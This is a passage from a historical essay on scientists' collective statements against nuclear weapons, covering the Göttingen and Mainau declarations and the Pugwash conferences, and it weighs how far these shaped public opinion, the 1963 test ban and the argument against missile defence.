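The two statements also competed for attention, and the Mainau Declaration received less. Kant reports that the response to it remained fairly weak, which he attributes partly to Russell's better preparation of the press and partly to a belief among Hahn's group that the declaration would attract attention without promotion. On balance, two statements still seem better than one, since the objections on each side were strong and a compromise would probably have dropped the conference proposal. But the Mainau group would have done well to hold a public launch.

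### The Göttingen declaration

Two years later, several of the same scientists pledged not to help make nuclear weapons, a step that neither text of 1955 had asked for. In 1956 the West German government began to consider nuclear weapons for its new army, and that October Franz Josef Strauss, who favoured them, became defence minister. This alarmed physicists on the government's own atomic commission, and on 19 November fourteen of them wrote to Strauss privately. They said that they had believed the government's renunciation of nuclear weapons to be final, and that none of them would help to make any. They asked for an assurance and warned that without one they would have to speak out publicly.

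Strauss received them in January 1957. He shouted at them, threatened them with the law on treason, and explained that he wanted a nuclear force for NATO's European members, not a purely German one. Weizsäcker later said that they left silenced but not convinced. He, Hahn and Heisenberg wanted to publish something, but most of the group did not, and Hans Kopfermann, Otto Haxel and Heinz Maier-Leibnitz thought they had done enough.

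On 5 April Adenauer told the press that tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were merely a further development of artillery. Weizsäcker drafted a reply within days. On 9 April Hahn sent the text to the chemist Fritz Strassmann by express registered mail. He wrote that he, Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Walther Gerlach and Born expected to publish it at the end of that week, and he asked for an answer by Friday the 12th. Eighteen people eventually signed, including Kopfermann, Haxel and Maier-Leibnitz.

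These three had known for months what the weapons could do and had already refused privately to work on them, so being persuaded of the danger cannot explain why they now went public. They may have been responding to the five names, which meant that nobody would have to speak alone. Adenauer's remark is an equally possible cause. It infuriated physicists all over the country on the same day, so they could have reacted alike without coordinating, as people do in Max Weber's example when they all open their umbrellas in the rain. Hahn's invitation and Adenauer's remark came too close together to separate their effects.

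The Göttingen declaration begins with the facts that a single tactical weapon had about the effect of the Hiroshima bomb and that one hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr temporarily uninhabitable. The signatories admit, as at Mainau, that mutual fear of hydrogen bombs helps to keep the peace, but they think it unreliable in the long run. They disclaim competence to advise the great powers, but advise their own government that a small country protects itself best by voluntarily giving up nuclear weapons of every kind.

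The signatories then pledged that none of them "would be willing to work on" producing, testing or using nuclear weapons. That wording comes from the University of Göttingen's English translation. The German original is broader, because it rules out taking part "in any way". The signatories did not call for an end to nuclear tests, and they promised to go on working for peaceful atomic energy.

### How a pledge differs from a warning

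A warning is a claim about the world, so an official who dislikes it can cite other experts, as happened with the Franck Report. Other experts can't refute a pledge in this way, because it concerns the signatories' own conduct, which they know best. Outsiders can also check later whether the signatories kept it, and a physicist who has publicly refused to build bombs would be embarrassed to join a weapons laboratory.

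On the day of the declaration, Adenauer said that its advice to a small country had nothing to do with scientific knowledge and was purely a matter of foreign and military policy. This was a reasonable reply to the advice, but it did nothing about the refusal. The British had interned six of the eighteen in 1945 for their leading part in Germany's wartime uranium project, and most of the others had some connection with it. A government that wanted a German bomb would have had trouble finding anyone else to build it.

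The pledge was easy to make in one respect, since nobody had asked the eighteen signatories to build a bomb. West Germany had promised in the Paris treaties not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, and three signatories had to explain afterwards that they were thinking of the future. Refusing early was still sensible, because a physicist who waits for the order may look like a traitor when he declines it, and he has to decline it alone. The signatories also gained prominence and reputation, according to Lorenz's dissertation on the declaration, which counts science policy strategy among their motives.

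A pledge not to work on weapons is also hard to keep if nobody can say where weapons work begins. In a passage of his memoirs that Kollert (2000) reproduces, Heisenberg worried that the officials in charge saw only a fluid boundary between peaceful nuclear technology and weapons technology. He feared that others might eventually take over the planned research centre at Karlsruhe for their own purposes. The eighteen had promised to support peaceful research by every means, so they needed a clear boundary.

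### What followed

Hahn released the text on a Friday, apparently so that people would read it over the weekend before the government could respond. Adenauer had the news agency's report by the afternoon, and Saturday's papers printed his answer next to the declaration. Strauss called it a reckless experiment. On 17 April Adenauer received five of the signatories, with Strauss and two generals present. In a joint communiqué, the government stated that it would make no nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask the physicists for help. Both sides supported general, controlled disarmament.

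That evening Adenauer wrote to the federal president that the "uprising of the atomic scientists" had taken him completely by surprise and had been very unpleasant at home and abroad. Strauss had told him that the scientists would do nothing.

The best way to see the effect of publicity would be to compare a private memorandum with a public statement, and the Göttingen case comes close to that comparison. The letter of November 1956 and the declaration of April 1957 contained much the same refusal. The physicists received a scolding ten weeks after the letter, but within five days of the declaration they had a meeting with the chancellor and a public assurance. Publicity clearly made a difference, although part of that difference may have come from voters the text persuaded, or voters Adenauer feared it would persuade before the September election.

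Adenauer's party had some reason to worry. At a national board meeting on 11 May, the leadership heard that 67 per cent of respondents in an unpublished poll opposed its position, according to minutes published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. But the pollsters had asked about stopping nuclear tests, which the eighteen had not demanded. In September the Christian Democrats won 50.2 per cent of the vote.

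*Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a fiftieth-anniversary press release from the physicists' own society, the Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft, makes the strongest claim for the declaration. It credits the ensuing debate with a substantial part in making the government abandon its plan and in keeping Germany from becoming a nuclear power. This goes too far, because in May 1957 the government secretly accepted an American proposal to equip NATO armies with nuclear delivery systems while the warheads stayed under American control. German units began training in early 1958. The declaration did help make a national bomb politically unthinkable, as Weizsäcker had hoped, but it did not keep the army from getting access to nuclear weapons.

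The pledge could not have prevented that, because American warheads did not require German physicists. Refusing to work gives experts influence only over projects that need their work. On everything else, the eighteen had to rely on persuasion, like anyone else who signs a warning. According to Kollert, nearly the same people founded the Federation of German Scientists in 1959, so the declaration may also have later helped them organize.

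### Mainau again, in 2015 and 2024

Laureates at Lindau have issued two more Mainau Declarations. The astronomer Brian Schmidt initiated the 2015 declaration, on climate change, and the physicist David Gross spoke for those who initiated the 2024 declaration, on nuclear weapons.

| Declaration | Subject | Signed at first | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Nuclear weapons | 18 | 52 |
| 2015 | Climate change | 36 | 76 |
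| 2024 | Nuclear weapons | 30 | 104 |

The 2015 signatories acknowledged that they were not climate experts, and they endorsed the assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Their names therefore added little independent evidence about the climate. But they aimed the declaration at a specific event, the Paris climate conference that December, and presented the text to the French president there. Google Arts & Culture's *History of the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings* records that 65 laureates attended that year, so nearly half did not sign on the day, though some may have left early.

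The Mainau Declaration 2024 repeats the opening and last sentence of the 1955 text almost word for word, but it asks for less. It calls on nations to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used again, but drops the demand that they renounce force. It also wrongly states that the number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown tenfold since 1955, when it has grown from three to nine. The 104 laureates who signed it seem to have endorsed the message without checking the figures, which is normal for such statements but makes their signatures weaker as evidence.

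The totals don't suggest that laureates are tired of signing declarations, but they are hard to compare because there are many more living laureates than in 1955 and email is faster than the post Hahn used. The totals also don't measure whether readers have lost interest. Repetition makes each signature less informative, because a laureate who has spoken out before tells colleagues little new about who is willing to speak. Fourteen of the first thirty signatories in 2024 had also signed the climate declaration.

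Repeating the declaration has been more effective at bringing people together. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) recounts that Schmidt and Gross proposed an assembly on preventing nuclear war after the 2024 declaration. In July 2025, about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago, partly off the record. According to the assembly's own summary, they produced 14 recommendations, whereas the Mainau texts had made a single demand of governments.

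Schmidt, Gross and the chemist W. E. Moerner took the recommendations back to Lindau a year later. The headline of the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) put the half-life of civilisation at 34 years, which means about a 2 per cent chance each year that civilisation ends, if the risk is constant. A reader can dispute that estimate, but it is at least new, and most of the 600 young scientists at the meeting were hearing the warning from these people for the first time.

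## How the Pugwash conferences worked

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto called on scientists to meet, and the meeting took two years to arrange. Jawaharlal Nehru offered to host it in New Delhi, and Russell's group sent out invitations for December 1956. Russell cancelled the meeting after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. By the time the crises had eased, India's support was no longer available. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis offered money if the scientists would meet in Monaco or aboard his yacht, but Russell rejected the idea. The organisers cabled Cyrus Eaton to ask whether his offer of July 1955 still stood, and he replied at once that it did.

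Rotblat's memoir gives events in that order. Nickerson, who worked from letters of the time, dates the decision to approach Eaton to September 1956, before the Hungarian uprising began, so the organisers may have been looking for other money while still pursuing the Indian plan. Either way, Eaton was a fallback. For more than a year the organisers did not use the letter he had written after reading the manifesto, but it then saved the conference.

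Eaton agreed to pay for travel and lodging on condition that the group met in Pugwash, his birthplace. He was also holding conferences there that summer for college presidents and deans. The organisers told him that their meeting was separate and that they would control its proceedings and publicity.

### The first conference

The participants gathered on 7 July 1957 in the village's Masonic lodge, which normally served as a one-room school. Villagers lent chairs, and guests who did not fit into Eaton's house slept in private railway cars or in people's homes. The 22 participants were fourteen physicists, two biophysicists, two chemists, a geneticist, a physiologist, a psychiatrist and a lawyer. The group included seven Americans, three Soviets, one Chinese and one Pole. Hermann Muller, who had told Russell that he was the wrong man to recruit Americans for such a meeting, attended. Russell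 was not well enough to travel and sent a tape recording.

Eric Burhop, who had helped with the preparations, also attended, but the organisers listed him as scientific staff rather than as a participant because Russell feared that his left-wing reputation would harm the project. In terms of the weighted threshold rule, Burhop's name had a negative weight for the people they wanted to attract. The organisers could include him in a meeting without publicising his name, which would have been impossible if he had signed a public statement.

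Rotblat and his colleagues thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. It did not, and he credits mainly the participants' profession. They knew one another's research, trusted one another's integrity and were used to settling questions by looking at facts.

The three agenda items support his view only in part. Scientific training evidently helped most with the first and most scientific item, the hazard from radiation. The Soviet and Western scientists at first seemed to disagree about it, but they soon found that they had approached the calculation differently, and they agreed on a substantial report. On the second item, the control of nuclear weapons, they managed only a list of topics for later debate. On the third, the responsibility of scientists, they adopted eleven points of common belief. One was that science develops best when free from any doctrine imposed from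 outside, which was a striking thing for Soviet and Chinese scientists to sign.

Leo Szilard joined the discussions and helped word the closing statement, but declined to sign it. He was willing to talk to Soviet scientists but usually declined to sign public statements.

### Why most of those invited stayed away

The organisers sent 64 invitations. Thirty scientists accepted, and 22 of them came. On 29 April 1957, ten weeks before the opening, Rotblat wrote to Russell that the "very poor response" worried him more than money did. The organisers were still inviting Americans in early July.

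Forty-seven per cent of the scientists invited to the closed meeting in Nova Scotia accepted, while a third of those on Russell's list of April 1955 signed the manifesto. A closed meeting should be easier to join than a public manifesto, because newspapers can't quote what participants say there. But the two rates are hard to compare, because the numbers are small, the people invited were partly different, and a trip to Nova Scotia took much more of a scientist's time than signing the manifesto.

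Rotblat later wrote that many of those who declined had previous engagements. Some feared that the conference had ulterior motives and would be politically biased. A small minority opposed the idea and said that scientists had no business meddling in such matters. The organisers met the same reluctance at the next few conferences, and by Rotblat's account it disappeared only after the sixth, held in Moscow in 1960. Attendance grew from 22 in 1957 to 175 at the London conference of 1962.

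The threshold rule, E ≥ T, could explain this. The organisers kept the discussions private but made attendance public by releasing photographs and a closing statement. Each conference therefore raised E by showing hesitant scientists more respectable colleagues who had met with Russians and returned to their jobs. The delay would also fit, because in Granovetter's model participation can rise slowly for a long time and then jump.

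But governments changed their minds at about the same time. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes the Moscow conference as highly significant in persuading officials in Washington and London that the meetings were useful to them. Both governments began to send their own people, mostly scientific advisers and defence intellectuals. Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, and Sir John Cockcroft, the head of British atomic research, both attended. A physicist who might have risked his security clearance by going in 1957 could now go with his government's approval, which lowers T, whatever E is.

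An official's name on the list of participants can also persuade others to attend. For example, a cautious physicist might come only if the weights he gives the other participants add up to at least 4. If he gives each of seven American colleagues +1 and each of three Soviet scientists −2, the total is 1 and he declines. If one government adviser whom he weights at +3 joins the list, the total is 4 and he goes. The weights are invented, but they show how a few officials could have persuaded scientists whom dozens of additional professors could not. Muller had hoped that Arthur Compton would play this role.

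There are also more mundane explanations. Around this time the organisers broke with Eaton, who had become an embarrassment to the Americans. They also chose whom to invite, often on a participant's recommendation, and probably learned to ask people who were likely to accept. Some sceptics may also have found out that the meetings were not propaganda, which would have changed their minds about Pugwash more than about the bomb.

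Attendance figures are not enough to choose between these explanations, because they depend on how many people the organisers invited. A historian would need the acceptance rate for each conference, by country and type of job. If numbers alone had reassured people, refusals should have declined about as much in neutral countries as in America. The decline should have been steepest among Americans and Britons who worked for their governments if approval mattered most. Rotblat's dates suggest that approval mattered more, because people were still refusing after five conferences with respectable participants, but the only evidence for those dates is one organiser's impression.

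### The rules

At the end of the first conference, the participants agreed unanimously to hold more and left the organizing to a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Cecil Powell, Rotblat, Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. Pugwash had no written constitution and no formal members, and anyone who had attended a conference was a "Pugwashite".

The committee chose the participants and invited them as individuals, who were supposed to represent only themselves. An invitation one year did not guarantee another. Participants could use what they heard but could not say who had said it, a practice known as the Chatham House rule. Journalists could not attend. After each conference the organisers published a statement of the main findings, and participants went home and privately shared the rest with any officials they knew.

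Much of this informality took planning. Kraft and Sachse say the committee set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and filled the evenings with banquets, concerts and picnics. They also regard confidentiality as a form of discipline. That seems right, since anyone who embarrassed the group might not be invited back. Chwe mentions repeated dealings of this kind as one way to deter people who would otherwise cheat. In the early 1960s the committee found even Russell, Pauling and Szilard troublesome, and all three became less involved.

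Pugwash had ten national groups by 1962 and 22 by 1967, according to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. An Austrian foundation paid for most of the third and fourth conferences. In the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid. This funding was steadier than relying on a millionaire, but it brought the meetings closer to governments.

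### Three types of meeting

When the committee first met, in Rotblat's office in London in December 1957, it had no instructions about the size or purpose of future conferences. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had thought of three possibilities.

| Type | Purpose | Main advocate in 1957 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large | Pass resolutions addressed to the whole world | Russell | Rare public meetings |
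| B: smaller | Clarify scientists' own thinking and study the social effects of science | Rabinowitch | Annual conferences |
| C: smallest | Discuss immediate political problems and influence governments | Szilard | Workshops of 25 to 30 people |

They had also sent a questionnaire to a small number of American and British scientists. Rotblat reports that the great majority wanted type B or type C, in about equal numbers. Only a few wanted type A, which would have meant another big public appeal two and a half years after the manifesto. The scientists may have thought public resolutions too risky or merely useless, but we can't tell which from the published result.

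Rotblat gave two accounts of the decision. In 1998 he wrote that the committee voted, for the only time in its history, and chose type C by a small majority, with occasional meetings of type B. In 2001 he wrote that the committee agreed to pursue both after two days of heated debate. Russell, who was in the chair and had started the enterprise, wanted large meetings that issued statements, and in both accounts he lost. According to Rotblat, Russell later thought the decision wise.

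### The Vienna Declaration

The main exception was the third conference, in September 1958, which met in the Austrian resort of Kitzbühel and finished in Vienna. Nearly 10,000 people came to Vienna's municipal hall to hear ten scientists speak, including Russell. There the group issued the Vienna Declaration, a six-page text that Rotblat and Rabinowitch had taken through several drafts. Its seven sections cover the need to end war, the conditions for ending the arms race, what a world war would mean, the hazards of bomb tests, scientific cooperation, technology in the service of peace, and the responsibilities of scientists. The organisers then sent it to scientists in many countries, and thousands endorsed it.

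The thousands of endorsements showed far wider participation than the manifesto's eleven names. Readers could also now judge an organisation, which they could not do when the manifesto appeared. Yet if Rotblat is right that suspicion lasted until after the Moscow conference, the endorsements did not overcome it. Endorsing a text by post is much easier than going to a meeting with Soviet scientists.

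The declaration also describes how Pugwash saw itself, claiming that scientists of different nations "easily find a common basis of understanding" despite their political differences. Kraft and Sachse call such claims myths and think Pugwash's leaders mostly knew this. At the conferences, participants constantly postured along national lines, especially during crises. The myths were still useful because they gave people a reason to come, and to stay when the talks went badly.

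### What private meetings can and cannot do

Because the meetings were private, participants could risk being wrong. Rotblat writes that original ideas often sound half-baked at first, and that nobody would have proposed them in front of journalists. A scientist could also ask the other side what it meant by a proposal, or admit a weakness in his own government's position, without having to defend the remark at home. Over dinner, a Soviet physicist could express the view that Malenkov had been punished for stating publicly.

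Trust grew in the same conditions, partly for trivial reasons. Eaton's future wife remembered that the Soviet guests in 1957 were wary of him, a famous capitalist, until they all tried to play croquet without a common language. It mattered more that the same people kept meeting. Rotblat and Rabinowitch both became close to Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group.

A workshop of 25 people contains 300 possible pairs, so over a few days each participant can have a real conversation with everyone else. At a conference of 175, most of the 15,225 possible pairs will never speak, so the annual conferences did much of their work in small groups.

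People sitting around one table can reach common knowledge of what each of them has said, but that common knowledge doesn't extend to people outside the room. Suppose a Soviet and an American scientist learn in a closed session that both governments would accept some form of inspection, and each reports this at home. Both governments may now know it, but neither can be sure that the other received the report, believed it, or knows that its rival did. They have only shared knowledge, and a government that needs more assurance before it acts must still get it through official talks or a public commitment.

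Private meetings also do little for people who were not invited. A young physicist in Leeds who wondered whether his seniors would support him if he criticised British nuclear policy could learn from a list of participants that some of them talked to Russians, but not what they had said. Closed sessions cannot attract a wealthy stranger, as the manifesto attracted Eaton, or frighten a government that is worried about voters, as the Göttingen declaration did. But they can give ideas to governments that are willing to listen. Kraft and colleagues describe the conferences as a forum for second-track diplomacy, in which private persons from rival states hold talks and can pass ideas to their governments without binding them.

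Russell and Rotblat soon divided mass campaigning and Pugwash between them. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British mass movement, began in January 1958 with Russell as president and Rotblat on its executive committee. They agreed that it would be wasteful for both of them to be active in both organisations, and that the two bodies might sometimes diverge. Rotblat left the campaign's committee after about a month to concentrate on Pugwash, while Russell moved on to direct action. At the London conference of 1962, Russell expected hissing because he thought himself so disreputable by Pugwash standards. He received a standing ovation, although the British science minister, Lord Hailsham, remained seated.

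### Who tried to control it

The first difficulty was Eaton. He initially kept strictly to the role of host, but in 1959 he insisted on changes to the wording of a conference statement, and he wanted the group to have a much higher public profile. He was also conducting something like a private foreign policy. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, recounts Eaton's 1958 visit to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow and his attacks on American surveillance, which he compared unfavourably with Hitler's. In 1960 Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in front of some 5,000 people in Pugwash. He liked to lump the scientists' conferences together with his own.

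The American members of the committee published a statement that thanked Eaton for his generosity and regretted that they could no longer accept it. Rotblat dates this to September 1959. Sachse says the final provocation was a news agency report of 13 September 1960, in which Eaton announced that "his" next conference would be in Moscow because Washington would not admit Chinese physicists. If the later date is right, the break came just before the Moscow conference, which strengthens the case that the break helped to end the refusals. The Americans also wanted to drop the name Pugwash. They proposed "COSWA", for Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and then, as a compromise, "P-COSWA" with a silent P, but the others refused both.

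American anti-communists remained suspicious, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's internal security subcommittee had a staff analysis, *The Pugwash Conferences*. But once officials decided that the group was genuine, they tried to use it. Rotblat began receiving unsolicited advice about whom to invite, what to discuss and what line to take. He later found a letter in which a senior British Foreign Office official complained of the difficulty of getting "Prof Rotblat to pay any attention to what we think" and wished for a new organiser of the British delegation. The letter is better evidence of Rotblat's independence than his memoirs, because its writer had no wish to flatter him.

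Soviet attempts to introduce propaganda began at the first session in 1957. Topchiev spoke no English and had brought an interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who added a lot of party propaganda when he translated Topchiev's opening statement. Rabinowitch, who was born in St Petersburg, told Pavlichenko that this was not quite what Topchiev had said and gave the correct version, after which Pavlichenko was more careful.

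In 1960 the Soviet government was planning a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Topchiev formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates. Some members were inclined to agree, since Pugwash also wanted disarmament. Rotblat argued that taking part in an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit the group in the West, and he prevailed. He says Topchiev took him aside afterwards and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Pugwash was willing to meet in Moscow, though, and held its own conference there that same year.

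The Topchiev story rests on Rotblat's word, but it is believable, because a party member may have to make a proposal that he hopes will fail. The story also shows how hard it was to tell what a Soviet participant thought. Topchiev's private thanks contradicted his formal request, and only someone who knew him could have heard those thanks.

Rotblat insists that several eminent Soviet participants, among them the physicists Peter Kapitza, Igor Tamm and Lev Artsimovich, spoke their minds whether or not they agreed with official policy. Kraft and Sachse, however, write that the state chose scientists from the Soviet bloc and China for their political reliability, and that officials briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, writes that the Communist Party decided soon after the manifesto appeared that some Soviet scientists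 should take part in the networks growing out of it, which suited its own disarmament campaign. The threshold rule therefore explains little about Soviet attendance, which depended on the Party's decisions.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, criticised Pugwash more harshly than any Western critic did. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, discusses his letters to the organisation from 1975 and 1982. In the second, he called the Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". He wrote that letter for the anniversary meeting in Canada, but it never reached the meeting and arrived in the West months later.

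Rotblat and Sakharov were describing different decades and probably different people, so both may be right. If Sakharov is right, a Soviet signature on a joint statement was weak evidence for what the statement claimed, as the Soviet names on the Stockholm Appeal had been. The conversations could still have been useful. Topchiev and Skobeltsyn had direct links to the Kremlin, while Western participants such as Rotblat and Rabinowitch had to rely on better-connected colleagues to reach a minister. An American who wanted an idea to reach Soviet leaders had good reason to prefer talking to a delegate those leaders trusted and would question on his return.

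## What the statements and conferences changed

Admirers of the 1955 statements and of Pugwash claim that the statements changed public opinion and led more scientists to speak out, and that the conferences changed government policy. Testing these claims means estimating what would have happened without the statements or conferences, and each claim needs a different comparison.

| Claim | Evidence that would show a counterfactual effect | Main rival causes |
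|---|---|---|
| Statements changed public opinion | The same poll question before and after July 1955, with a larger shift among people who had heard of the statements | Fallout and the tests themselves |
| Statements drew more scientists into speaking | Scientists who already agreed in private and first spoke out after seeing who had signed | New tests; less political risk |
| Conferences changed policy | Records of officials changing position after hearing an argument that reached them only through a participant | Public pressure; official talks; governments' own interests |

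### Press and public opinion

Rotblat remembered the press coverage of July 1955 as excellent worldwide, and wrote that hundreds of approving letters and cables followed. McMaster University, which holds Russell's papers, describes a more mixed reception, with sceptical and openly hostile comment, some of it from scientists who had declined to sign. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against the bomb, reconciles the two accounts in History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*. He writes that the press was doubtful at first and then mostly favourable, partly because Einstein's deathbed signature was such a good story.

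The coverage shows that the manifesto reached a large public, but not that it changed many minds. Letters congratulating Russell don't show this either, because people who write such letters usually agree with the warning already.

Polls could help show whether the manifesto changed public opinion only if pollsters had asked the same question before and after July 1955. The West German poll that alarmed Adenauer's party dates from nearly two years after the manifesto and a month after the Göttingen declaration. It measured how many people disliked nuclear tests in the spring of 1957, but not why. Even with matched polls, a rise in opposition could be due to the manifesto, the fallout, or both, because the nuclear powers went on testing throughout those years and Britain exploded its first hydrogen bombs in 1957. The timing might separate the two causes. A jump in the weeks after 9 July 1955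 would point to the manifesto, and a jump after each new series of tests would point to the fallout.

Opinion on testing is also an odd measure of the manifesto's success, since Russell deliberately left out any demand to stop the tests. Later writers tend to forget this. Even Kraft and Sachse, who edited a scholarly collection on Pugwash, describe the signatories as calling for an end to testing. The campaign against tests became so large that it seems to have affected how people remember the manifesto.

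The claim about public opinion is therefore the weakest of the three. The tests gave newspapers alarming news regardless of the manifesto, and the Lucky Dragon had already made fallout widely known. The manifesto may have helped people connect fallout with the survival of mankind, which is a different and larger worry, but I know of no measurement that isolates this effect.

### Pauling's petition

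In May 1957 Linus Pauling began collecting scientists' signatures on an appeal to end all nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* records that 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks. When Pauling took the appeal to the United Nations in January 1958, it had more than 9,000 signatures from over forty countries.

Pauling's petition drew more signatures than the manifesto's eleven, but that does not prove scientists had lost their fear of speaking. Russell had approached fewer than thirty people, while Pauling approached thousands. A fair comparison needs the share of those asked who agreed, which would require knowing how many scientists received Pauling's appeal and did not sign.

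The speed of the response is more informative, because few people change their minds about nuclear testing in a fortnight. Most of the 2,000 must have agreed with Pauling before they heard from him. His petition made that agreement public, and each scientist who saw the growing list had reason to expect that others would sign. This is good evidence that a petition can encourage people to take part by showing them that others are doing so. It is much weaker evidence that the manifesto had this effect, because the manifesto had appeared almost two years earlier.

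Speaking out had also become less dangerous by 1957. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts that Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser ended in 1954, after he had recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. By 1957, Senator McCarthy had lost his influence. A scientist whose threshold for speaking out had fallen for that reason might have signed Pauling's text without having heard of Russell's.

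History News Network traces the link through individuals. Pauling had signed the manifesto, Muller went on to warn about genetic damage, and Russell became president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. This is true, but these men signed because they were already willing to speak out in 1955, so their later activity would look much the same if the manifesto had influenced no one. The article also lists Andrei Sakharov among the scientists whom the manifesto prompted to act, but the dates make this doubtful. When the manifesto appeared, Sakharov was helping to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which his team tested that November.

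The Arms Control Association wrongly names Einstein among the signatories of the 1957 petition, two years after his death. Such errors are harmless in themselves, but they make separate statements look like one continuous movement, so readers tend to credit the earliest statement for what followed.

Alexander Haddow's letter of regret comes closest to showing that the manifesto moved someone who already agreed with it, but the letter records a feeling, not a public act. The manifesto probably made a few hesitant scientists bolder, but the size of Pauling's petition doesn't show that it did so for thousands.

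### The test ban of 1963

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of American negotiations with Moscow, notes that a moratorium began only seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted until 1961. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. France and China did not join, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

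Wittner argues that popular pressure brought this about. In his account, Eisenhower reluctantly accepted the moratorium in the face of strong public resistance to testing. Protests then made Kennedy draw back from atmospheric tests, and he chose Norman Cousins, a founder of the main American campaign against testing, to carry messages about a ban to Khrushchev.

Eisenhower's reluctance is the most useful part of this argument, because a leader's decision is evidence of pressure only if he didn't already want to make it. He had publicly said that nuclear weapons should be used "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The Soviet announcement of March 1958 is an obvious candidate for what moved him, since it made the United States look like the obstacle. But the announcement would have mattered much less if the public hadn't minded the tests, so both probably influenced him.

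Popular pressure explains the Soviet side less well. Soviet leaders did not face voters, and the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis, which had nothing to do with petitions, frightened both governments in October 1962, less than a year before the test ban treaty.

The historian Paul Rubinson gives scientists a larger role. His survey of writing on Pugwash, as summarised by Karnofsky (2019) in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, cites people closely involved in the negotiations who directly credited the conferences. Their testimony is valuable because negotiators know what they were thinking, but they often knew the Pugwash scientists personally and had nothing to lose by thanking them.

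Scientists mattered in the test-ban talks because physicists and seismologists had to judge how well instruments could detect violations. As the historian of science Barth explains, the United States had insisted since 1946 that an arms agreement without adequate controls was worthless. The value of a test ban therefore depended on reliable detection. In 1959 the two sides could not agree on how to detect small underground explosions, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

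This history weakens the strongest claims about Pugwash. East and West did not reach agreement on the question where scientists had most to offer, and the treaty became possible when the leaders set that question aside. Many of the scientists who worked on detection were also official delegates, so their influence can't be credited to private conferences. Private talks may still have helped by making each side familiar with the other's reasoning. According to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, the State Department in the early 1960s forbade advisers to the new American arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The ban suggests that American officials thought the talks could have consequences, though they may have expected harmful ones.

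Popular pressure helps to explain why Western leaders wanted a ban at all, and the dispute over detection helps to explain why the ban took the form it did. The treaty's terms fit Wittner's account rather well. It ended most of the fallout, which had frightened the public, but let the weapons laboratories continue testing underground, which was not what Rotblat or Russell had hoped for. Rotblat described the treaty as limited in scope, a brake on the arms race.

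### The argument against missile defence

There is a stronger case that Pugwash influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Because defending one's own cities sounds harmless, American scientists had to explain why they thought it was dangerous.

Part of their argument was that defences against warheads can drive an arms race. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a defence that can stop 300. The other can restore its threat by building 300 more warheads, which is usually the simplest and cheapest response. The first country then needs a bigger defence, and so on.

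Missile defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, and either could destroy 800 of the other's by striking first. The victim would still have 200 to fire back, enough to make the attack suicidal. If each country also had a defence that could stop 200 warheads, whichever struck first would escape retaliation. In a crisis, each would then have a reason to attack before the other did, much as the Franck committee had feared in 1945.

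The treaty allowed each country only two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile base. A later agreement cut this to one. The United States withdrew in 2002.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study by Rani, is the fullest attempt to test the story of how American physicists' argument against missile defence reached the Soviet leadership. It examines the evidence in *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The story has four links: American scientists came to distrust missile defence, they convinced Soviet scientists, the Soviet scientists told their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits because of what they had heard.

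The first link is well established. The Americans worked out the argument at home before bringing it to Pugwash. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann set it out in a paper for the conference at Udaipur, India, at the end of January 1964, and the paper is in the published proceedings. Kraft and Sachse quote Barth's view that Pugwash generated new ideas that shaped foreign policy, but in this case it passed on an existing idea.

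The evidence for the second link is also fairly good, because it concerns a known person whose view appears to have changed after he heard the argument. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, seems to have been deeply sceptical at the start of 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. However, this account comes from two American scientists who met him before and after. They wanted to persuade him, and he may have sounded more persuaded than he was out of politeness.

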